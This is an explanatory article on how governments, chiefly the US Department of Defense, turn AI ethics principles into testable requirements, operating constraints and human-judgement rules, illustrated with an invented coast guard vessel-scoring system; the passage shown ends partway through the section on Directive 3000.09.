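# Ethical guidelines for government-commissioned AI systems: how they are written, made binding, kept current and checked

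## Government-commissioned AI systems and the rules written for them

Ethical guidelines for government-commissioned AI systems are the principles a government sets for AI it orders for its own work, and the more specific rules officials derive from them. Armed forces order AI to find objects in drone footage, intelligence agencies to sort what they collect, and welfare and tax offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Officials at the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, told GAO for another review, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), that the department had counted 378 AI uses of its own by February 2026.

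### The parties

The commissioning body is the government organisation that orders a system and is responsible for its use. The supplier is the company that builds or provides the AI model or system. There is often also an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a larger system and sells that system to the government. In one example, Anthropic was the supplier and the data-analysis firm Palantir was the integrator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in 2025 how Palantir had Claude running inside mission software on classified networks.

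Operators are the soldiers, analysts or officials who use the system's output. The people affected are those who bear the consequences of that output. They have signed no contract and may never learn that a computer contributed to what happened to them.

When many parties work on one system, each can assume that someone else is responsible for the ethics. To prevent this, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires that someone hold defined responsibility for every element of a system, even one that combines parts from several suppliers. Some of that responsibility may rest with the outside companies that build or integrate the system.

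A commissioning body can specify more in advance for a system built for one mission than for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video, so that analysts could turn quickly to whatever looked unusual. For such a system, officials can write down the inputs, the expected outputs, who will read them and what counts as a mistake. A general assistant takes whatever its users type, and they can change what they use it for from one minute to the next. Both may use the same technology, since an integrator can put a general model into a mission system. The model is then judged by what the mission requires.

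In an invented example, a coast guard, the commissioning body, orders a system that scores 10,000 vessels a day for the risk of smuggling or illegal fishing and proposes some for boarding. An integrator has built the system around a supplier's commercial model. Watch officers read the proposals and decide which vessels to stop. The people affected include the crews, the owner whose catch spoils during a search, and anyone harmed by a smuggler whose boat the system had given a low score.

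An officer who spent one minute on each of the 10,000 vessels would need about 167 hours to get through one day's traffic, so checking them all would require seven officers on duty around the clock. No coast guard would staff that, so in practice nobody looks at the vessels with low scores. The officer still decides which vessels to board, but only from among those the system has flagged. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this sorting and filtering of information as one of the ways AI can complicate human responsibility.

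### Principle, requirement, constraint, evidence

An ethical principle is a general statement of what a system should be. One example is "governable", which roughly means that people can stop the system when it goes wrong. A requirement is specific enough to check by test or inspection. For the invented coast guard, a requirement might be that within sixty seconds of the watch commander pressing the off switch, every station stops receiving proposals and shows the old manual patrol list instead.

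An operating constraint limits what the system or its operators may do in use, and a particular person is responsible for keeping it. Here, the watch commander must press the switch whenever the feed of ship positions has been down for ten minutes. Evidence of compliance is the record an outsider could use to check whether the requirements were met. In this example, it consists of the timings from the shutdown test and a log showing when each feed failure occurred and when the commander acted.

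A system can meet its requirement while its operators break the constraint. The switch may pass every test, and on a busy night the commander may still leave the system running for an hour on stale positions. That breach would appear in the log but not in a test report on the switch.

### The American principles and their relatives

"Governable" is the Pentagon's own word. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, then chaired, recommended five principles after 15 months of consultation. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* gives them in shorthand as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department adopted all five in February 2020. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the press release that announced the decision,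 officials applied them to combat and non-combat work alike and presented them as an addition to the Constitution, the law of war and existing treaties. In plain words they come to this:

- Responsible: the department's people use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The invented coast guard might check whether its scores single out the boats of one fishing community for no good reason.
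- Traceable: the people who need to understand a system understand it well enough for their job, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and design documents.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it stays in service.
- Governable: engineers design the system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage it or switch it off if it does something nobody intended.

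Some of these principles are easier to check than others. Reliability and governability require things an inspector can look for, such as a list of uses, a test result or an off switch. Responsibility requires "appropriate" judgement and traceability requires "appropriate" understanding, but neither principle specifies how much is appropriate. Equity requires deliberate steps but no particular result, so a department that took those steps and still fielded a biased system would have complied with the principle's wording.

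Other bodies wrote similar lists. The UK Ministry of Defence has five principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability), and the first of them asks for respect even towards the targets of military action. NATO agreed on six in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The US Intelligence Community, the group of American intelligence agencies, also has six, which commit it to respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human-centred development, security and resilience, and scientific rigour; ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) dates their release to July 23, 2020. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

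The British, NATO and intelligence lists each include a statement that the principles do not supersede existing law, so the principles never permit anything the law forbids. They restrict lawful conduct only if someone turns them into requirements or operating constraints.

The Pentagon took that up in the following year. In a memo of May 26, 2021, the deputy secretary at the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles for all of the department's AI, "of any scale", in warfighting and in business. The memo set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice, under the name Responsible AI. They cover:

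- governance and oversight
- the trust of the troops, which the department is to earn through training, testing and real-time monitoring
- the whole cycle of buying and developing a system
- the validation of requirements
- cooperation with allies, industry and universities
- a workforce that knows the subject

The tenet on requirements comes closest to addressing the gap between principle and practice. Under it, the department is to write Responsible AI into the statements of what a system must do, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves for all the armed forces.

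The deputy secretary also ordered a detailed plan, with a final version due within 150 days, by October 2021. The plan came out in 2022 as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. According to GAO, it breaks the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, provides guidance and policy, and has since added a toolkit for project teams. The military services and defence agencies carry out the work and have to find the people and resources for it themselves. The pathway also gives a practical reason for the work, which is that people will adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

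### From purpose-built systems to general models

All of this dates from before ChatGPT, when a military AI system usually meant something like Maven. In July 2025 the Pentagon turned to the makers of general models on a new scale. CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and called its approach "commercial-first". The four companies were to develop "agentic" workflows for a variety of mission areas, in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than only answering a question.

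The awards were prototype other transaction agreements, which fall outside the US government's standard procurement rules and whose terms the parties largely negotiate themselves. The ceiling was a limit on spending, and the government committed far less. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award, one per cent of the ceiling, for each of three companies: Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, presumably the vehicle for xAI, which the notice does not name. OpenAI had signed its agreement a month earlier. The contract database HigherGov lists the same initial sum for that agreement, and a total of only about $2 million by March 2026.

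The description of the work matters more for ethical rules than the money does. The notices for all four companies use nearly the same words, calling for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges" in warfighting and enterprise domains, and don't specify a mission, inputs or outputs. OpenAI (2025) presented its agreement mainly as help with administration, such as health care for service members and the analysis of acquisition data, along with cyber defence. The government's notice for the same agreement includes warfighting.

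The Pentagon also gave its staff general models to use as they saw fit, and added models to existing platforms, including Maven Smart System. According to the German broadcaster DW, more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, by May 2026, five months after its launch. The division between general and purpose-built systems has become less clear. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

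The principle of reliability is hard to apply to a general assistant. It requires explicit, well-defined uses and testing within them, but an assistant with more than a million users has as many uses as those people think of. NATO has faced the same difficulty. Its revised AI strategy restates the six principles of 2021 and also observes that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology. A commissioning body can partly address the problem by defining the uses of each system itself, as the hypothetical coast guard does when it limits a commercial model to scoring vessels. However, the body still did not train the model and may know little about how the supplier trained it.

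A commercial model used by the government is subject to the government's own rules and to the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product. OpenAI stated in June 2025 that every use under its Pentagon agreement had to be consistent with its policies. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military contracts after a dispute over the company's safety rules, and that a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had, in GAO's summary, tied Responsible AI to models without usage-policy limits on lawful military applications.

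### Three open questions

The Pentagon's 2021 tenets were set out in a memo, which does not have the standing of a department instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", said Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added, though, that the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should implement it.

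The five principles have kept their wording since 2020, while the systems they cover have changed from image detectors to general models that a supplier can replace with a new version. If a supplier replaced the model used by the invented coast guard, its scores could shift overnight without anyone in the coast guard changing anything.

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, states on its *Responsible AI* web page that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project for the department. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But NPR reported that four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor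 the system once it was in use.

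## Turning an ethical principle into an operating constraint

The word "equitable" doesn't tell a watch officer to do anything. Before anyone can keep or break a rule about equity, the commissioning body has to settle several things that the principle leaves open, in roughly this order:

1. Name the harm to prevent or the value to protect.
2. Restate it for the mission: who could suffer, and through which output of the system.
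3. Choose something to measure.
4. Set a threshold, the figure at which the result stops being acceptable.
5. Turn the threshold into a limit on the system's design, on how operators use it, or on how the organisation around it works.
6. Name an owner for the limit, and the evidence that will count as proof that the owner kept it.

The Pentagon's 2022 pathway has a similar aim. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, summarised one of its goals as AI requirements that are "testable, operationally relevant, and reusable". Relevance and reuse can conflict. Officials can reuse a time limit for switching a system off with little change, but they have to write a new limit on bias for each mission because different people could suffer.

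### Equity on the invented coast guard system

The coast guard and every figure in this example are invented. Suppose the coast guard's system scores 10,000 vessels a day, of which 4,000 are small fishing boats. During a trial, patrols board every vessel the system flags, about 100 a day, and find out which flags were right.

The harm here is a needless search. A fishing crew can lose the day's catch to one, while a cargo ship may lose an hour. For this mission, the aim is that the coast guard should not search innocent fishing boats much more often than other innocent vessels. It has reason to worry about this because small boats often carry no transponder, and the model gives a higher score to any vessel that isn't broadcasting its position.

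In the trial the system flags 60 fishing boats a day, of which 48 turn out to be clean and 12 are breaking the law. It flags 40 other vessels, of which 30 are clean and 10 are not. There are two obvious things to measure, and they give different pictures:

- The share of flags that were wrong is 80 per cent for fishing boats (48 of 60) and 75 per cent for other vessels (30 of 40). By this measure the system looks close to fair.
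- The share of clean vessels that the system flagged is 1.2 per cent for fishing boats (48 of 4,000) and 0.5 per cent for other vessels (30 of 6,000). By this measure a clean fishing boat is 2.4 times as likely to face a search.

Strictly, the coast guard should divide by the number of clean vessels in each group. Nobody knows that number, because patrols never board vessels the system doesn't select, but nearly all vessels are clean, so the group total is close enough.

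A patrol commander who wants to avoid wasted trips will care about the share of flags that were wrong, while a fisherman will care about his chance of being searched. Since the harm is searching an innocent crew, the coast guard should use the fisherman's measure. A team that chose a measure without naming the harm could easily have picked the commander's and reported in good faith that the system was fair.

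The threshold is a cap on the ratio between the two groups. The coast guard can meet a cap by requiring a higher score before it flags a fishing boat, which also lets some offenders through. These are the invented daily results for fishing boats, if nothing changes for other vessels:

| Cap on the ratio | Clean fishing boats searched | Offending fishing boats caught |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (ratio 2.4) | 48 | 12 |
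| 2 | 40 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 9 |
| 1.25 | 25 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 7 |

Suppose the head of operations chooses a cap of 1.25. Then 23 fewer innocent crews a day face a search than with no cap, and four more offenders get away.

The coast guard could still meet a cap on the ratio without wrongly flagging fewer fishing boats. If it wrongly flagged 28 more cargo ships and yachts each day, the ratio would fall to 1.24. So the head of operations also bars the system from flagging more than 0.7 per cent of the clean vessels in either group.

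The resulting limits apply to design, use and organisation. On design, the integrator sets a separate cut-off score for small fishing boats, and the system can't flag a boat solely for a missing transponder signal if the law doesn't require that boat to carry a transponder. On use, if a month's figures exceed either threshold, watch officers ignore the scores for fishing boats and use the manual patrol list for them until the head of operations approves a correction. On organisation, an analyst outside the patrol command calculates the figures, and the head of operations is responsible for the constraint. The evidence is the boarding log, broken down by type of vessel. It must include some boardings that officers chose at random, because otherwise the coast guard would learn nothing about vessels with low scores. The number of boardings needed for a meaningful ratio is a sample-size question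 for testing.

### A stop command on the same system

The invented coast guard already has two numbers for "governable", and both need a reason. The off switch must take effect within sixty seconds, and the watch commander must press it after ten minutes without ship positions.

Sixty seconds makes sense if an officer takes about two minutes to read a proposal and radio a patrol boat, because a proposal that arrives just as the commander presses the switch will then disappear before anyone acts on it. Ten minutes is harder to defend. In that time a trawler at 8 knots covers about 1.3 nautical miles, and a patrol will still find it, but a smuggler's speedboat at 40 knots covers nearly 7, so the patrol will find no boat or stop the wrong one. If the mission is mainly to catch fast boats, the limit should be nearer two minutes, and the commander will have to switch the system off far more often.

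An off switch also covers only part of the Pentagon's principle, which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences as well as the ability to disengage. A commander who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to use the switch. The coast guard therefore needs a requirement for detection too, perhaps an alarm when the system proposes twice the usual number of vessels in a shift, or none at all. If officers have relied on the system for two years and forgotten how to plan a patrol without it, the commander will also hesitate to use the switch, however fast it works. To prevent that, the coast guard needs an organisational limit, such as a monthly shift with the system off, with the roster as evidence that it took place.

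### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards the Pentagon's prototype contracts for commercial technology, began trying to apply the five principles to real projects in March 2020, a month after the department adopted them. It released its Responsible AI Guidelines on November 15, 2021 (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon helped write them. A DIU spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) said that, unlike most ethics guidelines, they were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

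The guidelines consist mainly of questions on three worksheets, which the vendor, the military customer and DIU's programme manager answer during a project. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the phases. In planning, officials and contractors work out what system would solve a given problem; in development, they repeatedly write and evaluate code; in deployment, they put the system to use. According to *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the worksheets prompt teams to identify who might use the technology, who might be harmed by it, what the harm would be and how to avoid it, both before the system exists and after it enters service. On the invented coast guard project, a team that answered these questions honestly would have had to list the fishing crews at the planning stage.

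Eleven vendors tried the guidelines in 2022, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)'s *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The report names no question that changed a project, but it gives more detail on which questions were hard. Questions about modelling harms and plans for dealing with errors could need long answers, while DIU expected a shorter answer about the choice of metrics. Several vendors at first wrote too little for anyone to judge whether the project complied.

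One vendor didn't want to explain how it was checking for unintended bias because it feared exposing its algorithm. DIU resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it needed only a description of the metrics the vendor used in training and deployment, not the source code. This is a useful precedent for the coast guard, which can check its cap on wrongful flags by counting outcomes, without access to the inside of the supplier's model.

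DIU estimated that each worksheet would take a vendor two to six hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages, with wide variation according to risk. That is little time for a military project, but it excludes the time government staff spent. Each project also had a DIU programme manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team of technical and ethical specialists, and DIU called the demand on staff considerable. It recommended including the work in the contract's statement of work from the start, so that vendors could price it.

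DIU also noticed that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested using that grasp to help choose between bidders. It gave no figures, and with 11 vendors, a few generally capable firms could explain the pattern.

By this time DIU was describing the guidelines differently. The review classes them as programme recommendations and calls the process "focused less on compliance" than on bringing problems into the open. A contract may require a vendor to follow them, usually by completing a worksheet that DIU accepts, but a team can succeed without resolving the problems it found if it has documented them. A vendor could report that its system wrongly flags fishing boats 2.4 times as often as other vessels, change nothing, and still complete the worksheet properly. DIU wanted vendors to admit weaknesses without fearing legal consequences, because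 a vendor that is penalised for every weakness it reports will report fewer. The worksheets therefore help a project name the harm and choose a measure, but somebody else has to set the threshold and enforce it.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) incorporated the worksheets into a larger toolkit. CDAO's launch notice of November 14, 2023, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, presents it as a key product of the 2022 pathway. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) explains how the toolkit works; Johnson was its chief architect.

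A project team starts with the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. The team rates each risk by how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. It then carries out an assessment called SHIELD, which has six groups of activities done in sequence. The team records each problem it finds in a "statement of concern", which it tracks for the life of the system. The assessment links to a database of more than 70 tools, such as software for finding bias in data.

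The toolkit divides a project into seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. Between stages there are "gates", sets of essential questions for the team to consider before moving on. Johnson and Hanna define the gates as recommended considerations, although the name suggests a barrier. The toolkit also has a chart for each of about twenty roles, from mission commander to data steward, showing who does a task, who gives final approval, who helps, who must be consulted and who needs to know. Of the six steps above, the toolkit is strongest on naming owners.

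At the ideation stage in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* web application, the team proposes mitigations for each statement of concern and starts to plan how it will assess them. One question is how the team will measure whether the mitigations reduce the burdens on operators, commanders, developers and senior leaders. All of them are on the government's or the supplier's side. A fishing crew that loses its catch is not on the list, though a careful team could include it through another question. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has nearly the same question but includes "moral injuries", the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. The web application omits moral injuries and uses "risk" in places where the overview uses "ethical".

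In December 2024 the office added a version for generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The new version keeps the structure and much of the content of the original, with new or altered questions and 33 more tools, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It also has a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the task. That question comes before any ethical threshold, and for the invented coast guard the answer might well be no, since ranking vessels doesn't require a model that writes text. The office promised regular updates and planned to move the contents into the existing web application.

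It is less clear how much anyone uses either version now. GAO's October 2026 review describes a branch of the AI office that plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools across the department, so officials have not abandoned them. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds, from the same GAO review, that the department's coordinating council for this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because, officials said, they had spent time on the generative AI toolkit. During that gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with.

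The toolkit's funding is unclear. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows $9.3 million for 2025 in the budget line that included the toolkit, and no money requested for 2026. But it also describes the work as "consolidated and realigned", so the funds may simply have moved, and it lists further toolkit pilots for both years.

There seems to be no public count of the projects that have used the toolkit or of those that failed to pass a gate. The best clue is a GAO survey, published almost three years after the toolkit's launch, in which four of ten officials reported no requirements in line with the department's tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also covers this finding. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, but if the toolkit were in general use, fewer of the ten should have lacked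 such requirements.

### An Australian ethics plan and an engineering standard

Australia's defence scientists approached the problem through contracts. In 2019 they brought 104 people from 45 organisations to a three-day workshop in Canberra. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it the following February. Because participants thought that existing principles could contradict one another, the report groups the issues into five "facets" instead of listing new principles. Each facet has its own question: responsibility (who is responsible for the AI?), governance (how do people control it?), trust (how can they trust it?), law (how can they use it lawfully?) and traceability (how do they record what it does?).

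The method has three tools. A checklist covers the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, the role of human operators, and the experts and tests the project will use. A risk matrix lists an action, a timeline, a responsible person and a status for each activity. For projects above a certain ethical risk level, the contractor also has to write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan.

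The plan would be a formal deliverable, like a test report or a manual. The draft form requires the contractor to describe countermeasures against misuse, name its legal and ethical experts, set the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests, and explain how it will supervise its subcontractors. On the coast guard project, the integrator would have to state when it would test for bias and how it would hold the model's supplier to the same standard. The commissioning body could withhold acceptance if the plan was missing or empty, which would give it more leverage than a voluntary worksheet does.

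However, it was only a proposal. Devitt and colleagues labelled the form an example not approved for official use, and the report does not represent the Australian government's position. A later *Case Study* from the Defence Science and Technology Group applied the method to a command and control system that was still only envisioned. The drafts also don't specify what level of ethical risk should trigger the plan. And the team uses the matrix to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring an issue, not the risk to people, even though searching innocent fishing crews might harm them without affecting those objectives.

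The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* sets official rules for how its teams implement the ministry's principles. The ministry calls the document in many ways an "aiming point", because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, applies to any kind of system, not only defence systems. The project team first describes the setting and the people whom the system will affect. It then asks those people which values are at stake, ranks the values, writes ethical requirements for the most important ones, and derives technical requirements from those. As the design develops, the team checks it against the risks to each value and keeps a record that others can follow. This process is close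 to the six steps above, with more work at the beginning. For the coast guard, someone would have to talk to fishermen before the integrator chose a measure.

Johnson and Hanna list IEEE 7000 among the sources of the Pentagon's toolkit. But DIU's review found that the department had never told vendors which outside standards it wanted them to follow. A standard of this kind also governs the process rather than the result, so two teams could follow it faithfully and settle on different caps, such as 2 and 1.25.

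### When principles conflict

These methods assume that a project can follow all its principles at once, or at least work out which matter more. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted this in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep disagreement about what they require, and that AI developers lack the long-established professional norms that help doctors apply their own principles.

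The coast guard faces such conflicts. A cap on wrongful flags promotes equity, but it means the coast guard misses four more offenders a day. Someone could fairly call that a loss of effectiveness, which is part of "reliable". To check whether the scores single out one fishing community, the coast guard has to record which community each boat belongs to, and the people in that community may not want the government to keep such a database. The Pentagon's five principles are not ranked. Johnson and Hanna describe Responsible AI as an approach that "navigates any tradeoffs", but give no rule for doing so.

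One reply is that nobody could rank the principles in advance. Courts weigh rights against each other case by case, which works because judges give reasons that later judges can read. A project does its own weighing when it translates a principle into a threshold, and IEEE 7000 at least makes the ranking explicit. This reply seems right but incomplete, because projects also need an equivalent of case law. The Pentagon's pathway planned a repository of AI requirements that projects could share, which Smith lists under the same goal as testable requirements. If the repository held the reasons along with the numbers, the next project with a conflict between equity and effectiveness could see how the last one had dealt with it. Otherwise, two coast guard districts might set opposite priorities under the same five words without knowing it.

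### The threshold as a value choice

The cap of 1.25 came from a judgement that sparing 23 innocent crews a search was worth letting four offenders go. It looks like an engineering figure because it has two decimal places and is listed with hardware requirements in the specification, but no measurement led to it. A fisherman, a customs officer and the parent of someone who died from smuggled drugs might each have chosen another row of the table.

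DIU expected that vendors could answer the question on metrics briefly, which is a small example of how such a judgement can go unnoticed. The invented coast guard's system looked fair or unfair depending on which of two metrics was chosen. An engineer at the integrator could have made that choice in an afternoon without anyone in the coast guard knowing there was one to make.

Leaving out the number still leaves a trade-off, however. With no cap, the trial system searched 48 innocent fishing crews a day to catch 12 offenders, though nobody had chosen that ratio. If the threshold is written down, people can see it and argue about it. An official who answers for the mission should set it after seeing the whole table and hearing from people on both sides of the trade-off, and should sign for the result. The toolkit's role charts allow for this, since they name the person who gives final approval.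 The exact figure will still be somewhat arbitrary. Nobody could give a good reason for 1.25 over 1.3, any more than for most speed limits, and a commissioning body does better to admit that than to present the figure as a finding.

### Checklists that change nothing

A team can also fill in every worksheet and then build what it would have built anyway. The nearest experimental evidence is about codes of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

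Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random (34 students and 56 professionals), that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others (29 students and 49 professionals) that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short stories about ethical problems at work, most drawn from posts on a programmers' forum. For each story, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

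The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 stories, for students or professionals. In one story, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. About one in ten professionals would have copied the data, whether they had seen the code (5 of 49) or not (6 of 56). The results didn't change when McNamara and colleagues left out two students who apparently hadn't looked at the code.

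The null result has limits. In the story about responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code and 59 per cent of those without it chose the same option, but the study was too small to show whether that gap was real or due to chance. Participants stated what they would do, and nobody observed what they did. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal rather than with no mention of ethics. Earlier research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

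Students who mentioned one real scandal, however, did answer differently. Some of the stories resembled real scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that cut a car's emissions only during inspections. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen when the researchers asked about news stories, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who hadn't mentioned it were more willing to build it (p = 0.013). The researchers didn't control who knew about the scandal, so the 19 may have differed in other ways, perhaps by following the news more closely. Still, the result suggests that a vivid case may influence decisions more than a list of principles, and a planning worksheet could easily include one.

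The experiment is better evidence about principles than about worksheets. Reading a code takes a few minutes and requires no response, whereas a vendor had to give DIU written answers, and DIU's staff asked for more when the answers were thin. Some testimony suggests that this sort of exercise can affect a system's design. Kainos, an IT company that worked with Britain's Defence AI Centre, describes workshops in which its engineers and the ministry's experts listed possible harms under each of the ministry's principles, then added selected mitigations to the project plan. That is a supplier's account of its own work, and it gives no example of a feature that changed as a result. A project team could test for such changes by recording its intended design before the first worksheet and comparing it with what it built. On the coast guard project, this would mean checking whether the cut-off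 score for fishing boats had changed.

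## What a rule requiring human judgement demands

Governments that set operating constraints on AI often start by requiring that a human decide. An inspector can at least look for a person, so this rule seems easier to check than one requiring a system to be "equitable". But the wording usually leaves open what the person decides, how much they know at the time, and whether they could realistically have decided otherwise.

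### The wording and scope of Directive 3000.09

The best-known rule requiring human judgement is in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first version, in 2012. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase had not changed and had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

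The rule requires that the weapon be designed so that people can exercise judgement, but it does not require them to do so each time the weapon is used. Other clauses cover use. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. No clause defines "appropriate", and "the use of force" could mean one shot or a whole operation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities from 2012, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

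The directive covers weapons that apply lethal or non-lethal force, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. It binds only the Defense Department and does not cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic observed. It would not cover an American version of the invented coast guard system, because that system scores vessels rather than firing at them and because it does so for law enforcement.

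In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human judgement requirement. This seems to overstate the memo's effect, because in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which makes sense only if the directive was still in force.

### Approval, supervision and control

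A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". People usually take "in the loop" to mean that the machine can't act until a person approves the action, which is a stricter rule than the 2023 directive sets. The phrase doesn't appear in the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon may build and field such weapons, in most cases after a review by senior officials.

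A supervised machine acts unless a person stops it. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised", and their operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or too much is happening at once. A system that needs approval then stays idle, while a supervised one carries on.

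Campaigners and many governments at the UN prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". They have no agreed definition, but generally mean that the person understands the system and the situation, has time to think, and can intervene. A person can exercise judgement without control, or control without judgement. A commander who launches a missile that will search for its own target exercises judgement at the launch but has no control afterwards. A tired operator who presses "approve" every time a light comes on mechanically controls the weapon but exercises no judgement.

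The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three different wordings of the requirement for human judgement among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which again leaves someone to decide what is appropriate.

### The rule in four situations

Suppose the invented coast guard borrows the American phrase and requires appropriate levels of human judgement over boardings. During a smuggling alert it lowers the cut-off score, and proposals rise from about 100 a day to 100 an hour. Two officers are on watch and must approve each one. Between them they have 7,200 seconds an hour, or 72 seconds per proposal, if neither takes a break or is interrupted. At the usual two minutes per proposal, the job would need four officers. If ten of the proposals are difficult and take five minutes each, the other 90 get 47 seconds each.

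A human has still approved every boarding. Because an operator selects each target, a weapon with the same arrangement would count as semi-autonomous under the directive and would need no senior review. The directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target.

The head of operations could instead approve a class of targets in advance, such as every speedboat that scores above 90 in a certain strait between midnight and dawn. This is a real decision by a person who had time to think, but that person doesn't know which boats will be there. If a rescue charity's speedboats go out that night to help a sinking ferry and score above 90, they will be approved targets even though nobody has judged whether they should be.

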